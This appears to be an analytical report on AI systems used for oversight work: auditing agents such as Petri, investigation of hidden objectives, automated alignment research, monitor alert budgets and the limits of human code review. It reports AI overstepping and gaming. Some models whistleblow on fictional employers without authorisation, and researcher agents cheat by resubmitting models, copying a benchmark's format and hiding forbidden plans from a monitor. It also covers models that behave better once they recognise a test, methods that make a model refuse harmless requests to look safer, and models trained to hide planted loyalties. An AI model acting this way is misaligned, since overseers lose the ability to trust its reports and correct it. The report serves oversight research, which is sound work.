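Labs now use AI systems for four jobs that oversight staff used to do mostly by hand: probing a model for bad behaviour, writing evaluations, investigating hidden causes of behaviour, and devising fixes. In published tests, AI does each job fairly well when researchers can mark its work, either because they planted the fault themselves or because a benchmark exists. It is much harder to say how well AI finds faults nobody has thought of.

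### Probing a model

An auditing agent is an AI system that probes another model for bad behaviour with little human direction. Probably the best known is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. As Anthropic describes it, a test with Petri has four steps:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of something to try, such as whether a model will resort to blackmail to protect its goals.
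2. An auditor model plans the test and plays everyone and everything the target model deals with. It writes the user's messages, invents tools and makes up their results. It can also go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else.
3. A judge model scores the transcript for deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and other faults.
4. The researcher reads the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

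The second step accounts for most of the time saved. To run such a test by hand, someone has to build the tools, write the fake emails and documents, and read everything the model did. With Petri, trying a new idea takes minutes of a researcher's time. Anthropic's pilot ran 111 seed instructions on 14 models, or at least 1,554 conversations. At half an hour each, they would have taken a person 777 hours, about 15% of the invented lab's red-teaming hours for a release.

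The pilot also found more of the unauthorised whistleblowing that Anthropic had already seen in Claude Opus 4. Petri ran the conversations, but researchers chose which features of the scenario to change, one at a time. Some models tried to report their fictional employers even when the "wrongdoing" was harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

Petri's scores can't show what it misses. To measure that, researchers plant faults in a model and count how many an agent finds. In 2025 Anthropic did this with a similar red-teaming agent, which it had built to test Claude 4. The agent held hundreds of conversations in parallel and found seven of ten planted behaviours. With only ten behaviours tested, its true detection rate for such behaviours could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The agent also produced many transcripts that were only possibly worrying, and a person had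 to review them.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, found that a person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had altered to misbehave, while the agent alone identified only one.

### When a model recognises the test

Many capable models can detect when they are being tested, and some behave better as a result. This gives the tests a shared blind spot that running more conversations doesn't remove.

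Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) tried to make the scenarios more believable. A classifier now checks each of the auditor's actions before it reaches the target model, and triggers a rewrite if the action seems implausible. Researchers also revised the seed instructions by hand, adding specific names and places, cutting wording that implied nobody was watching, and moving the opportunity to misbehave to later in the conversation. Some clues that the scenario was a test had to stay, because a test of whether a model abuses unusual authority has to give it that authority, even if this looks odd.

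On Claude models, the new instructions alone cut the rate of test recognition by a median of 21.7%, the classifier alone by 37.2%, and both together by 47.3%. With both changes, a model that had recognised 40 of every 100 tests would still recognise about 21.

The researchers could count only the cases in which a model wrote that it might be in a test. They expected unspoken recognition to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much. The changes also led several models to take fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for. When researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had missed the opportunity to misbehave because it was hidden so well among ordinary material, so the decrease was not clear evidence of better behavior.

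In May 2026 Anthropic announced a third version of Petri, with an add-on called Dish that runs tests using a model's real system prompt (its standing instructions) and the software that normally surrounds it, which is better than asking an auditor model to imagine them. The new version also connects to Bloom, a tool that examines a few chosen behaviours in depth, whereas Petri covers many behaviours in less depth. Anthropic handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that no AI lab would control it.

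People found most of the unrealistic details in Petri's scenarios by reading transcripts, and each new generation of models may notice details that the last one didn't. A lab that relies on automated probing therefore needs someone to keep reading transcripts for these details.

### Writing evaluations

Anthropic's second agent from 2025 writes evaluations. A researcher names a behaviour, and the agent designs a test for it, writes the code, runs it and analyses the results. To check the agent's work, Anthropic ran the tests on models with and without the behaviour. The tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs.

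If the invented lab ordered 50 evaluations from such an agent, about 44 would work and six would not. The lab couldn't easily tell which six, because testing an evaluation on a model known to have the fault means training such a model first. Anthropic's agent failed mostly on a small set of subtle or rare behaviours, so reordering a failed evaluation may well produce another that doesn't work. An assessor who hears that AI wrote most of a lab's evaluations could ask how many of them the lab has tested on a model known to have the relevant fault.

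The agent also needs someone to name the behaviour to test. Anthropic's researchers spend most of their time thinking up behaviours and scenarios, according to the company's advice on writing seed instructions for Petri. They draw on real incidents, other people's research and conversations with colleagues. Tests are now quick to build, so their range depends more on the range of people's ideas.

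### Investigating causes

Anthropic's third agent investigates why a model behaves as it does. It can talk to the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, those tools led it to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often, and a further check confirmed this.

Anthropic tested this agent on an exercise that human teams had already done. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes how researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams who didn't know the goal to investigate. The agent found the goal in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions. It tended to stick with an early hypothesis. The success rate rose to 42% when Anthropic ran many copies in parallel and pooled their findings.

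Pooling helped less than it could have. By the detection formula, four independent attempts at 13% each would have a 43% chance of at least one success, and 20 would have a 94% chance. Anthropic ran many copies, so either the copies tended to fail for the same reason or the pooling step sometimes failed to select the right answer.

Agents have a clear advantage over people in this kind of exercise because a person who has played the game once knows the answer, while a lab can replay it with fresh copies of an agent. The lab can vary the tools each copy gets and see which tools help. Searching the training data and using interpretability tools were essential to winning. External evaluators often can do neither, so buying more computing power would not give them the same success rate.

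Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger trial in *AuditBench*. They made 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, such as secret political loyalties, and trained them not to confess when asked. An investigator agent then examined every model 16 times with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of 11,648 investigations. If each investigation took a person one eight-hour day, all of them would take about 93,000 hours, nearly as many as the invented lab's 60 staff work in a year.

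The agent could submit up to ten guesses per investigation, and with ordinary conversation alone, at least one was right about 37% of the time. The best tools, which had a second model generate many varied prompts, raised this above 50%. Success depended heavily on the behaviour. Flattery was easy to find because it showed up in nearly every response. But with one group of models that quietly argued against AI regulation, the agent failed every time until it had a tool for reading their internal activity, which raised its success rate to 88%. For this group, a lab would have gained nothing by repeating investigations that used conversation alone.

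Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good tools often didn't help the agents. Some agents used a tool five to ten times and then went back to ordinary conversation, while others followed a false lead. Sometimes an agent saw the hidden behaviour but didn't recognise it as the answer. An experienced investigator reading the agent's notes might catch that last mistake, so a person and an agent working together are more likely to succeed than either alone.

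The 2025 figures come from agents built around much older models, so current agents probably do better. However, the models they investigate have improved too. Researchers also planted all the faults in these tests, and faults that arise by accident in training could be easier or harder to find.

### Devising fixes

Fixing a model's faults has been slow because researchers have to propose a method, train a model with it and check for side effects. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that a shortage of human researchers is holding back alignment research. They built agents that outperformed people on one open problem, how to train a strong model with only a weaker one to supervise it. The agent in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with very little human help.

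The broadest test so far came in August 2026, when Chen, Wen and Kirchner (*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*) set agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten kinds of alignment failure, one at a time. Four AI "librarians" first searched the literature and wrote a shared survey of known methods. Five agents then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours, repeating a cycle. Each agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method and described it in a short paper before it had any results. An AI monitor checked the code for rule-breaking. The agent then had about 30 minutes on one processor to train a small model, and a separate program scored the outcome.

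The score is the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that a method closes:

(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)

A model that was honest in 40% of tests before training and 91% afterwards would have closed 85% of the gap. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined them so that a method scored zero unless it improved on every one.

| Failure | What the model does | Gap closed |
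|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Games the measure of success instead of doing what the user wants | 96% |
| Deception | Says something it knows is false when under pressure | 82% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Helps with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets someone's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
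| Privacy violation | Reveals personal information it shouldn't | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes covert or harmful steps for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

The best methods also reduced the failures on a benchmark that the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

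For comparison, 28 safety researchers proposed their own methods, with up to eight hours per idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that Claude's methods closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the proposals of six experienced researchers averaged 20%. The researchers couldn't revise their proposals after seeing results, whereas the agents made more than 150 attempts in a single run and kept the best. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller difference than the averages suggest. Anthropic sees the result mainly as a reason to have Claude find promising methods and people refine them.

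The agents' lower cost is harder to dispute. Chen and colleagues estimated an agent's model fees at about $4 an hour and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours would cost about $960, excluding training costs, which is less than the $1,200 for one researcher's eight hours' work on a proposal.

In an early trial on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 ways to fix an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which is more capable than Sonnet 5. After about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the gap, while the version Anthropic released after full training closed 72%. But these scores came from Petri and covered only the same ten failures, and a released model needs to behave well in many other ways.

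### What the scores leave out

An agent that works towards a score will improve what the score measures and little else. When Chen and colleagues gave a team of agents only one benchmark for prompt injection, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed 2% of the gap on a second benchmark and −12% on a third, where the model became worse than before. The method had raised the score without fixing the underlying fault. Using several benchmarks helps, but people have to find or write them. In this study, people read about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each benchmark.

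People also have to anticipate side effects. In a longer run on a model with 32 billion parameters, agents worked on ten failures together. The version with the highest safety score got 48, but the researchers rejected it because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version they accepted scored 22. Of the 73 versions they rejected, 69 refused too many harmless requests. Refusing more is an easy way for a model to look safer, and the researchers caught it because they had set a limit on refusals before the run began.

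The checks in the main experiment didn't catch everything. They tested general knowledge, school mathematics and instruction following, and rejected any method that clearly harmed one of them. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, and for five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. None of these drops was large enough to fail the check, which could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Nobody measured skills such as writing or translation, so the methods could have damaged those unnoticed.

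The agents also tried to cheat. The monitors found attempts in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts, or 2.4%. In 26, an agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it made training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer (some transcripts fell into more than one group). No cheating attempt became a reported result. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that it caught most attempts, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its written reasoning. But the monitor was also Opus 4.8, so the count would miss any trick it doesn't recognise as cheating.

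### Many attempts, one method

The agents used one published technique, training a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, in 98% of their proposals for reducing sycophancy. For power seeking, 95% of their proposals came from one family of methods. Most of their hundreds of attempts were variations on an idea already popular in the literature.

Chen and colleagues tried to increase the variety of methods that AI agents develop against jailbreaks by starting each of five agents from a different human idea. They sorted the resulting methods into eight types and measured how evenly the agents used them. At the start, the variety was equivalent to using 3.7 types equally, compared with 2.8 for teams whose agents all started from the same idea. The advantage disappeared within about 20 attempts. By the second half of the run, both groups were down to the equivalent of 1.3 types, and the varied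 start had not produced better results.

Convergence isn't always bad. If one method works best, a sensible team will settle on it, and across the ten failures, scores kept rising while variety slightly declined. People converge too. On deception, the best human idea and the best AI idea both trained the model to give the answer it would give without pressure. When AI judges rated how surprising the ideas were, the human proposals for sycophancy and power seeking scored 36 and 41 out of 100, slightly below the agents' winning methods at 39 and 42.

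The researchers also made the agents more original by rejecting any proposal that an AI judge found too predictable. This raised the winning methods' surprise scores to 64 and 66. In Petri's tests, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the old one, but the new method for sycophancy was worse. A lab can therefore get unusual ideas with fairly little effort, as long as it has a good independent test to sort the good ones from the bad.

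A narrow search weakens oversight most when the lab has no test for the faults it is looking for. If 200 agents look for unknown faults and 98% of them search in the same way, the lab has the equivalent of far fewer than 200 independent reviewers.

### Whether different models miss the same faults

One remedy is to use models from several developers, but its value depends on how often those models make the same mistakes, and the evidence is fairly discouraging. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If models picked their wrong answers at random on questions with four options, the figure would be 33%. Models from the same developer shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models made similar mistakes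 even when different companies had built them.

AI judges also seem biased towards answers like their own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as capabilities grew. A lab that has one Claude model judge another may therefore get inflated scores, and using a competitor's model as the judge would probably reduce the problem without removing it.

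One AI reviewer can also make another's mistake worse. Outside investigators relied heavily on AI analysts when they examined the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Semafor describes a case in which one AI analyst played down a sign of malice and a second suggested that the first had still overstated the concern.

Using auditing agents from different developers can still be worthwhile. Suppose a model has 100 faults and one agent always misses 40 of them, however often the lab runs it. An agent from another developer also always misses 40. If the faults they miss were unrelated, both agents would miss about 16 of the same faults, and together they could find 84. Even if they had 30 missed faults in common, they could find 70 together, compared with the 60 the first agent could find alone.

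There is little direct evidence on whether mixing models from different developers improves audits. Calboreanu (2026), in *Iterative Audit Convergence in LLM-Managed Multi-Agent Systems*, planted five defects in a 114-line set of instructions for AI agents and had models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI look for them. Together, the models found all five in 12 attempts. But a single model that independently found just 30% of the defects on each attempt would also be expected to find nearly 99% of them in 12 attempts. The result is therefore compatible with a benefit from mixing models but doesn't show one.

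In the main part of the same study, Calboreanu used only Claude agents to check more than 7,000 lines of real instructions. The agents found 15 defects in the first round, 36 more over the next seven, and none in the ninth. They found some of the later defects only because the checks had become broader or earlier repairs had introduced new errors. Repeated checks by one model are useful, but a clean final round can't rule out defects that Claude consistently overlooks.

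Petri makes it fairly easy to mix models from different developers, since the auditor and the judge can be different models. For version 2.0, Anthropic used auditors from two developers and judges from three, producing 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target model. This is harder before a release, because a lab may not want to send transcripts from an unreleased model to a competitor. It could instead run an open-weight model on its own computers, which would be less capable as a reviewer but would behave differently from the lab's own models.

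### Where the extra breadth is cheap

AI adds the most breadth for the least staff time when someone has already described what to look for. The invented lab's red team has 5,333 hours per release to cover 480 cells, each a combination of harm, language and setting. Suppose it takes two hours to write and refine a seed instruction for each cell. Covering all 480 would then take 960 hours, or 18% of the team's time, not counting time spent reading transcripts. If the team could spend the remaining 4,373 hours on the 48 most severe cells, each would get 91 hours instead of the 44 it had under the lab's earlier plan. The team could reuse most of the instructions for the next release, and adding a setting or repeating every test 50 times would mostly require computing power.

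AI systems only partly remove the need for more staff to cover extra languages and specialist subjects. An auditor model can hold a conversation in Amharic or about virology, but a lab without an Amharic speaker or a virologist has to trust another model's judgement about whether the answers were harmless.

AI systems give almost no help with harms that aren't on the grid. An agent may come across one while testing something else, as Petri did with the models that tried to report harmless acts, but someone has to notice that it matters and add it to the grid. AI can also suggest additions, but these are likely to resemble what is already in the literature unless the lab pushes for unusual ones and has people who can tell which are worth testing.

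Automated coverage is therefore a risky reason to cut staff. If the invented lab halved its red team to ten, the team would have about 2,667 hours, which would leave about 36 hours for each of the 48 most severe cells after it wrote seed instructions for the whole grid. On paper, that is close to what 20 people managed without AI, and all 480 cells would have a test. But if the ten who left included the only virologist and the only speakers of three languages, nobody remaining could tell whether the tests in the cells that need that expertise or those languages were any good.

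## How many AI-raised alerts and AI-written changes people can check

AI systems can read everything a model does and write most of the code around it, but people still decide which suspicious cases are real and which code to trust. With automation, oversight is therefore limited by how many of these decisions staff can make. At OpenAI, for example, AI reads nearly all of its internal coding agents' sessions, and people check only the more serious cases.

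### An alert budget

The ten people who check alerts at the invented lab have a combined 16,000 hours a year, so at half an hour per alert they can check 32,000 alerts. If the lab's model has ten million sessions a year, they can check every alert only if the monitor flags no more than 0.32% of sessions.

Suppose 100 of those sessions are bad, perhaps because an agent copied files it had no permission to access, and the monitor flags 90 of them. The other 31,910 alerts are false alarms, so only about one alert in 350 is real. Most alerts are false even though the monitor flags only 0.32% of harmless sessions, because harmless sessions outnumber bad ones by about 100,000 to one.

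In symbols, if a share *b* of sessions is bad, and the monitor flags a share *d* of the bad sessions and a share *f* of the harmless ones, the share of alerts that are real is

*b* × *d* / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

The monitor could raise only 810 false alarms a year if it still caught 90 bad sessions and one alert in ten were to be real. Its false alarm rate would have to fall to about a fortieth of what it was.

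Each checker gets 3,200 alerts a year, or 16 per eight-hour day. Nine of these are real, about one every 22 working days. A checker who dismissed every alert unread would be right 99.7% of the time, so the lab needs to judge its checkers by the share of real alerts they recognise rather than by how often they are right.

Handling 32,000 alerts would also take all of the checkers' time. Alerts are likely to come in bursts, for instance after a release, and checkers with no spare time would never clear the backlog. If the lab kept a fifth of their time free, they could handle 25,600 alerts, or 0.26% of sessions. With ten people working in shifts, fewer than two would be on duty at any hour, so an alert on a busy night could wait for hours while the agent kept working.

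### More sessions, or fewer checks

If use of the model doubled to 20 million sessions, 200 of them bad, the same monitor would raise 64,000 alerts, of which 180 would be real. The staff could check only half. If they picked at random, they would find 90 bad sessions, as before, but would miss 110 instead of ten. The monitor would have failed to flag 20 of those, and nobody would have opened the alerts for the other 90.

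The lab could hire ten more checkers, or allow 15 minutes per alert instead of 30 and accept more mistakes. Having the monitor rank its alerts would be cheaper. If the more suspicious half contained 160 of the 180 real alerts, the same ten people would find those 160 by checking only that half. The table assumes that checkers recognise every real alert they open.

| Invented lab | Alerts | Alerts checked | Bad sessions found | Bad sessions missed |
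|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million sessions, all alerts checked | 32,000 | 32,000 | 90 | 10 |
| 10 million sessions, random tenth checked | 32,000 | 3,200 | 9 | 91 |
| 20 million sessions, random half checked | 64,000 | 32,000 | 90 | 110 |
| 20 million sessions, most suspicious half checked | 64,000 | 32,000 | 160 | 40 |

Checking a random tenth of the alerts takes one person only a year and gives the lab a rough estimate of how many are real. If the checker found nine real alerts in the sample, the total among all the alerts could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 170. The lab could tell from such a sample if bad behaviour had become several times more common, but most of the flagged sessions would go uninvestigated.

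A second AI system could also read the alerts before people do. If it discarded 90% of the false alarms and 10% of the real alerts, about 3,270 would remain, and roughly one in 40 would be real. Checking them would take one person about 1,640 hours, or a year of work. The other nine people could investigate the real cases properly or check alerts from a more sensitive monitor. However, nobody would see the nine real alerts that the second system discarded, or the ten bad sessions that the first monitor missed.

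### Rare alerts and tired reviewers

People tend to miss a larger share of the things they are searching for when those things are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in simulated searches of luggage for weapons, among other tasks. Reading an AI agent's log is a different task, so the effect on people who check alerts could be smaller or larger.

If the invented lab's checkers recognised only 70% of the real alerts, they would find 63 bad sessions instead of 90. If two people checked each alert separately and their mistakes were independent, they would recognise 91% of the real alerts they checked, but they would get through only half as many alerts, 16,000. If that half were chosen at random, they would find about 41 bad sessions, fewer than the 63 found with single checks. If the monitor's ranking put 80 of the 90 real alerts in that half, they would find about 73. Second checks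 are therefore worth the time only if the ranking is good.

The closest evidence on how reviewers of AI work change over time comes from code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI-written changes to public software projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth, and they left 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

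The median wait for a review also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues think the best explanation is that reviewers got used to approving AI-written code as their workload grew. However, they did not measure the code's quality directly, and the agents' developers updated them during the study. Better code would get more approvals and need fewer comments, so improvements to the agents could also explain much of the pattern.

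Among alert checkers, the habit would probably be to dismiss alerts, since nearly all of them are false. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and taking a second look at long runs of approvals. Rotation should work for alert checkers too. They could, for instance, spend every other month on red-teaming. A long run of dismissals is weaker evidence of carelessness, because even a perfect checker at the invented lab would have about a one-in-four chance of seeing 500 false alerts in a row.

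Staging some bad sessions would be a better test. If staff staged 100 a year and the monitor flagged 90, checking them would take only 45 hours. The lab would learn how many the monitor missed and how many the checkers wrongly dismissed. Staged sessions would also roughly double the share of alerts that point to bad sessions, which might help checkers stay attentive. The lab would learn much less from reading sessions the monitor did not flag. Reading a random 1,000 of them would take 500 hours, with about a 0.1% chance of finding any of the ten bad sessions the monitor missed.

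### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of what happens to human review when AI speeds up other work. It covers a mid-sized company that makes customer-support software for other businesses. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes merged per engineer per month within twelve months. The company paid for AI coding tools and did not limit their use. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026.

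Comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading, because developers who adopted AI early were already far more productive than the rest. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's monthly output before and after that person first used an AI tool. They then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, because people start at different times. In its stricter version, the equation is

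log(changes by developer *i* in month *t*) = *α*ᵢ + *γ*ₜ + *β* × Adoptedᵢₜ + error

Here *α*ᵢ accounts for lasting differences between developers, and *γ*ₜ for anything that affected everyone in a given month, such as a holiday or a new model. "Adopted" is 1 in months when the developer used AI and 0 otherwise, so *β* measures the effect of using AI. The method works only if, without AI, the users' output would have followed the same trend as their colleagues'. Output before adoption was consistent with this assumption, but developers chose when to start, so the researchers are more confident that AI helped than about how much it helped.

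Output per active developer rose from 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Starting to use AI raised a developer's output by about 12%, and further use brought it to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The rest of the increase reached all developers at once, and the study can't show how much of it came from AI. Developers did not seem to be splitting up their work to meet the target, because the median change grew from 35 lines to 61.

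The total number of changes grew by a factor of 3.1 while the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of 1.5, so the number of changes per reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of proposed changes with | Early in the study | Late in the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
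| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

The median reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, but the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. The share of all changes approved without comment stayed near half only because the total number of changes grew so much.

The number of changes without human review grew more than their percentage did, because the company was also handling more changes. For every 100 changes it once handled, 11 had no human review. Later it handled 310 in the same time, and about 99 had none, nine times as many. The number with a written human comment rose from 39 to about 65, so people were reviewing more code than before, but the total number of changes grew faster.

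The company coped by letting more changes skip human review, and late in the study it began letting software approve some of them. Reviewing did not get faster. The slowest tenth of merged changes that a person had commented on took at least 73 hours from start to finish in 2026, compared with about 63 hours before the surge.

Even so, the share of changes that reversed earlier ones fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change than after other changes, but new features increased by about the same amount. The extra fixes therefore seem to reflect more development activity overall rather than more mistakes.

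### Whether the missing reviews mattered

Results may have stayed steady because the human reviews the company no longer does had found little. The older inspection studies make this plausible, since fewer than a fifth of the issues recorded in the Lucent experiment were true defects. The automated reviewers may also have caught much of what people used to catch. If so, the company saved a lot of time without missing many more problems.

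Alternatively, reversals and quick fixes may not measure what human reviewers used to catch. Someone has to notice a mistake before reversing it, and mistakes may go unnoticed for longer when fewer people read the code. A security hole or a clumsy design might cause no trouble for a year, and AI wrote most of the company's code only in the last months of the study. Reviewing code also teaches people how it works, which they need to know when something breaks. He and colleagues treat the results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality and do not rule out slower damage.

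For ordinary bugs, the first explanation seems more likely, because a large increase in bugs would probably have led to more fixes fairly soon. But the study offers little reassurance about the faults a frontier lab should fear most, because the reversal rate would have looked the same if two of the 196,212 changes had quietly disabled a safeguard.

A lab could test this on its own code by having people thoroughly examine a random sample of the changes that only AI had reviewed. Examining 300 changes at an hour each would take 300 hours. If the reviewers found no serious faults, the lab could be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such changes had a serious fault that a careful person would recognise. That result would be useful for assessing ordinary bugs, but it would provide almost no evidence about sabotage in one change out of 100,000.

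### What developers say about the load

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents a theory, with 67 links between causes and effects, based on what software developers write about their work. The researchers collected 38,709 articles and Reddit threads, used language models to label the themes in a random sample of 3,100 relevant ones, and then developed the theory largely by hand.

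One developer wrote that reviewers' throughput "grows linearly with headcount", while AI multiplies the output of each person producing code. Others described skimming instead of reading when the load became too heavy, or getting so tired that they approved changes by reflex. Several thought the tidiness of AI-written code made them less suspicious of it. The theory also includes a vicious circle in which people who review carelessly learn less about the code, which makes them worse at reviewing it.

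These posts are opinions, mostly from people who feel strongly enough to share them, and AI may have written some of them. They suggest what a lab should look for but can't show how common each problem is. Some developers say automated review finds real defects, while others say it misses the subtle ones.

Human review declined at the company that He and colleagues studied, but Agarwal and colleagues found that it became more common in public projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. In mid-2025, more than half of the AI-written changes that these projects accepted had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen to about 14%, roughly the same as for human-written changes. The difference may be that projects like these rarely have an executive demanding twice the output.

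The figures also depend on who counts as a reviewer. For 40% of the AI-written changes, only the developer who had asked the agent for the code examined it, while about 22% of human-written changes were examined only by their author. AI-written changes look better reviewed than human-written ones if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and worse reviewed if not. An assessor should not count that developer, because someone who gave an agent a bad instruction may not see what is wrong with the result.

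### Review at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have described human review as a limit on their own work. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautioned that lines of code overstate the gain in productivity. It also said human code review had become a new bottleneck, which it called a sign of Amdahl's law.

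Amdahl's law comes from computing. If a share *s* of a job can't be sped up and the rest becomes *k* times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *k*)

Suppose review takes 20% of the time needed for a change, and AI makes everything else eight times as fast. The whole job then becomes only about 3.3 times as fast, and review takes up two-thirds of the remaining time. Even if everything else took no time, the job would be only five times as fast. At that point, a manager who wants more speed can get it mainly by cutting review.

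Anthropic has responded by having Claude read every proposed change before it can merge. When the company analyzed past incidents on claude.ai, it found that this review would have caught about a third of the bugs that caused them. In an interview for Fortune's *Claude Code is writing all the code* (2026), Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's coding product, described a system of several Claude reviewers with different perspectives and claimed that "we catch pretty much every bug".

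The two figures measure different things. The bugs behind past incidents had already got past Anthropic's engineers, so they were probably harder to find than most, and a team of AI reviewers may do better than a single one. The claim about "pretty much every bug" is hard to check because Anthropic can only count the bugs that someone eventually finds. The one-third figure is more useful to an assessor because it shows that AI review catches some bugs that human reviewers miss, and that two-thirds of the bugs behind these incidents would have got past both.

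At OpenAI, a team of three engineers, later seven, built an internal product in five months without writing any code by hand. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) reports that people's capacity to check quality became the bottleneck, and that the team made human review of changes optional. The project grew to about a million lines, including documentation. Reading all of it once at 200 lines an hour would take 5,000 hours, which is most of the time seven engineers work in five months.

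Lopopolo argues that when agents produce far more work than people can check, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". That seems reasonable for an internal test product that a few hundred colleagues use and the team can fix the same day. It is a poor rule for the code that protects a model's weights, because nobody can undo a theft.

In October 2026, Anthropic similarly warned investors in its registration filing that human reviewers may be unable to keep pace with the speed and complexity of autonomous systems (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). It also warned that models could develop too quickly for the company to put adequate safety measures in place (Ortutay, 2026, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*). Companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and Anthropic's list ran to 93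 pages, so these warnings were not forecasts. Still, they fit what the company had already said about its own code.

### Choosing which changes people read

A lab that can't review every change can reserve human review for those that could do the most harm. Suppose the invented lab's engineers propose 20,000 changes a year and a careful human review takes half an hour, so reviewing them all takes 10,000 hours. If AI multiplied the number of changes by 3.1, as at the company He and colleagues studied, there would be 62,000 changes, and reviewing them all would take 31,000 hours, nearly twice what the ten alert checkers work in a year. But if only 5% of the changes affected safeguards, monitoring, evaluation scoring or access to the weights, people could review those 3,100 in 1,550 hours, or about one person's working year.

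The lab would have to decide which changes belong in that 5%. Selecting changes by the files they touch would be safer than relying on an AI system's descriptions, since a model that misunderstood or concealed what a change did could keep it away from human reviewers. A list of files could still miss important changes, because a change to an ordinary shared library might switch off a monitor that depends on it. The lab could spend another 300 hours reviewing 600 of the remaining changes, chosen at random, and add any files that turned out to matter to the list.
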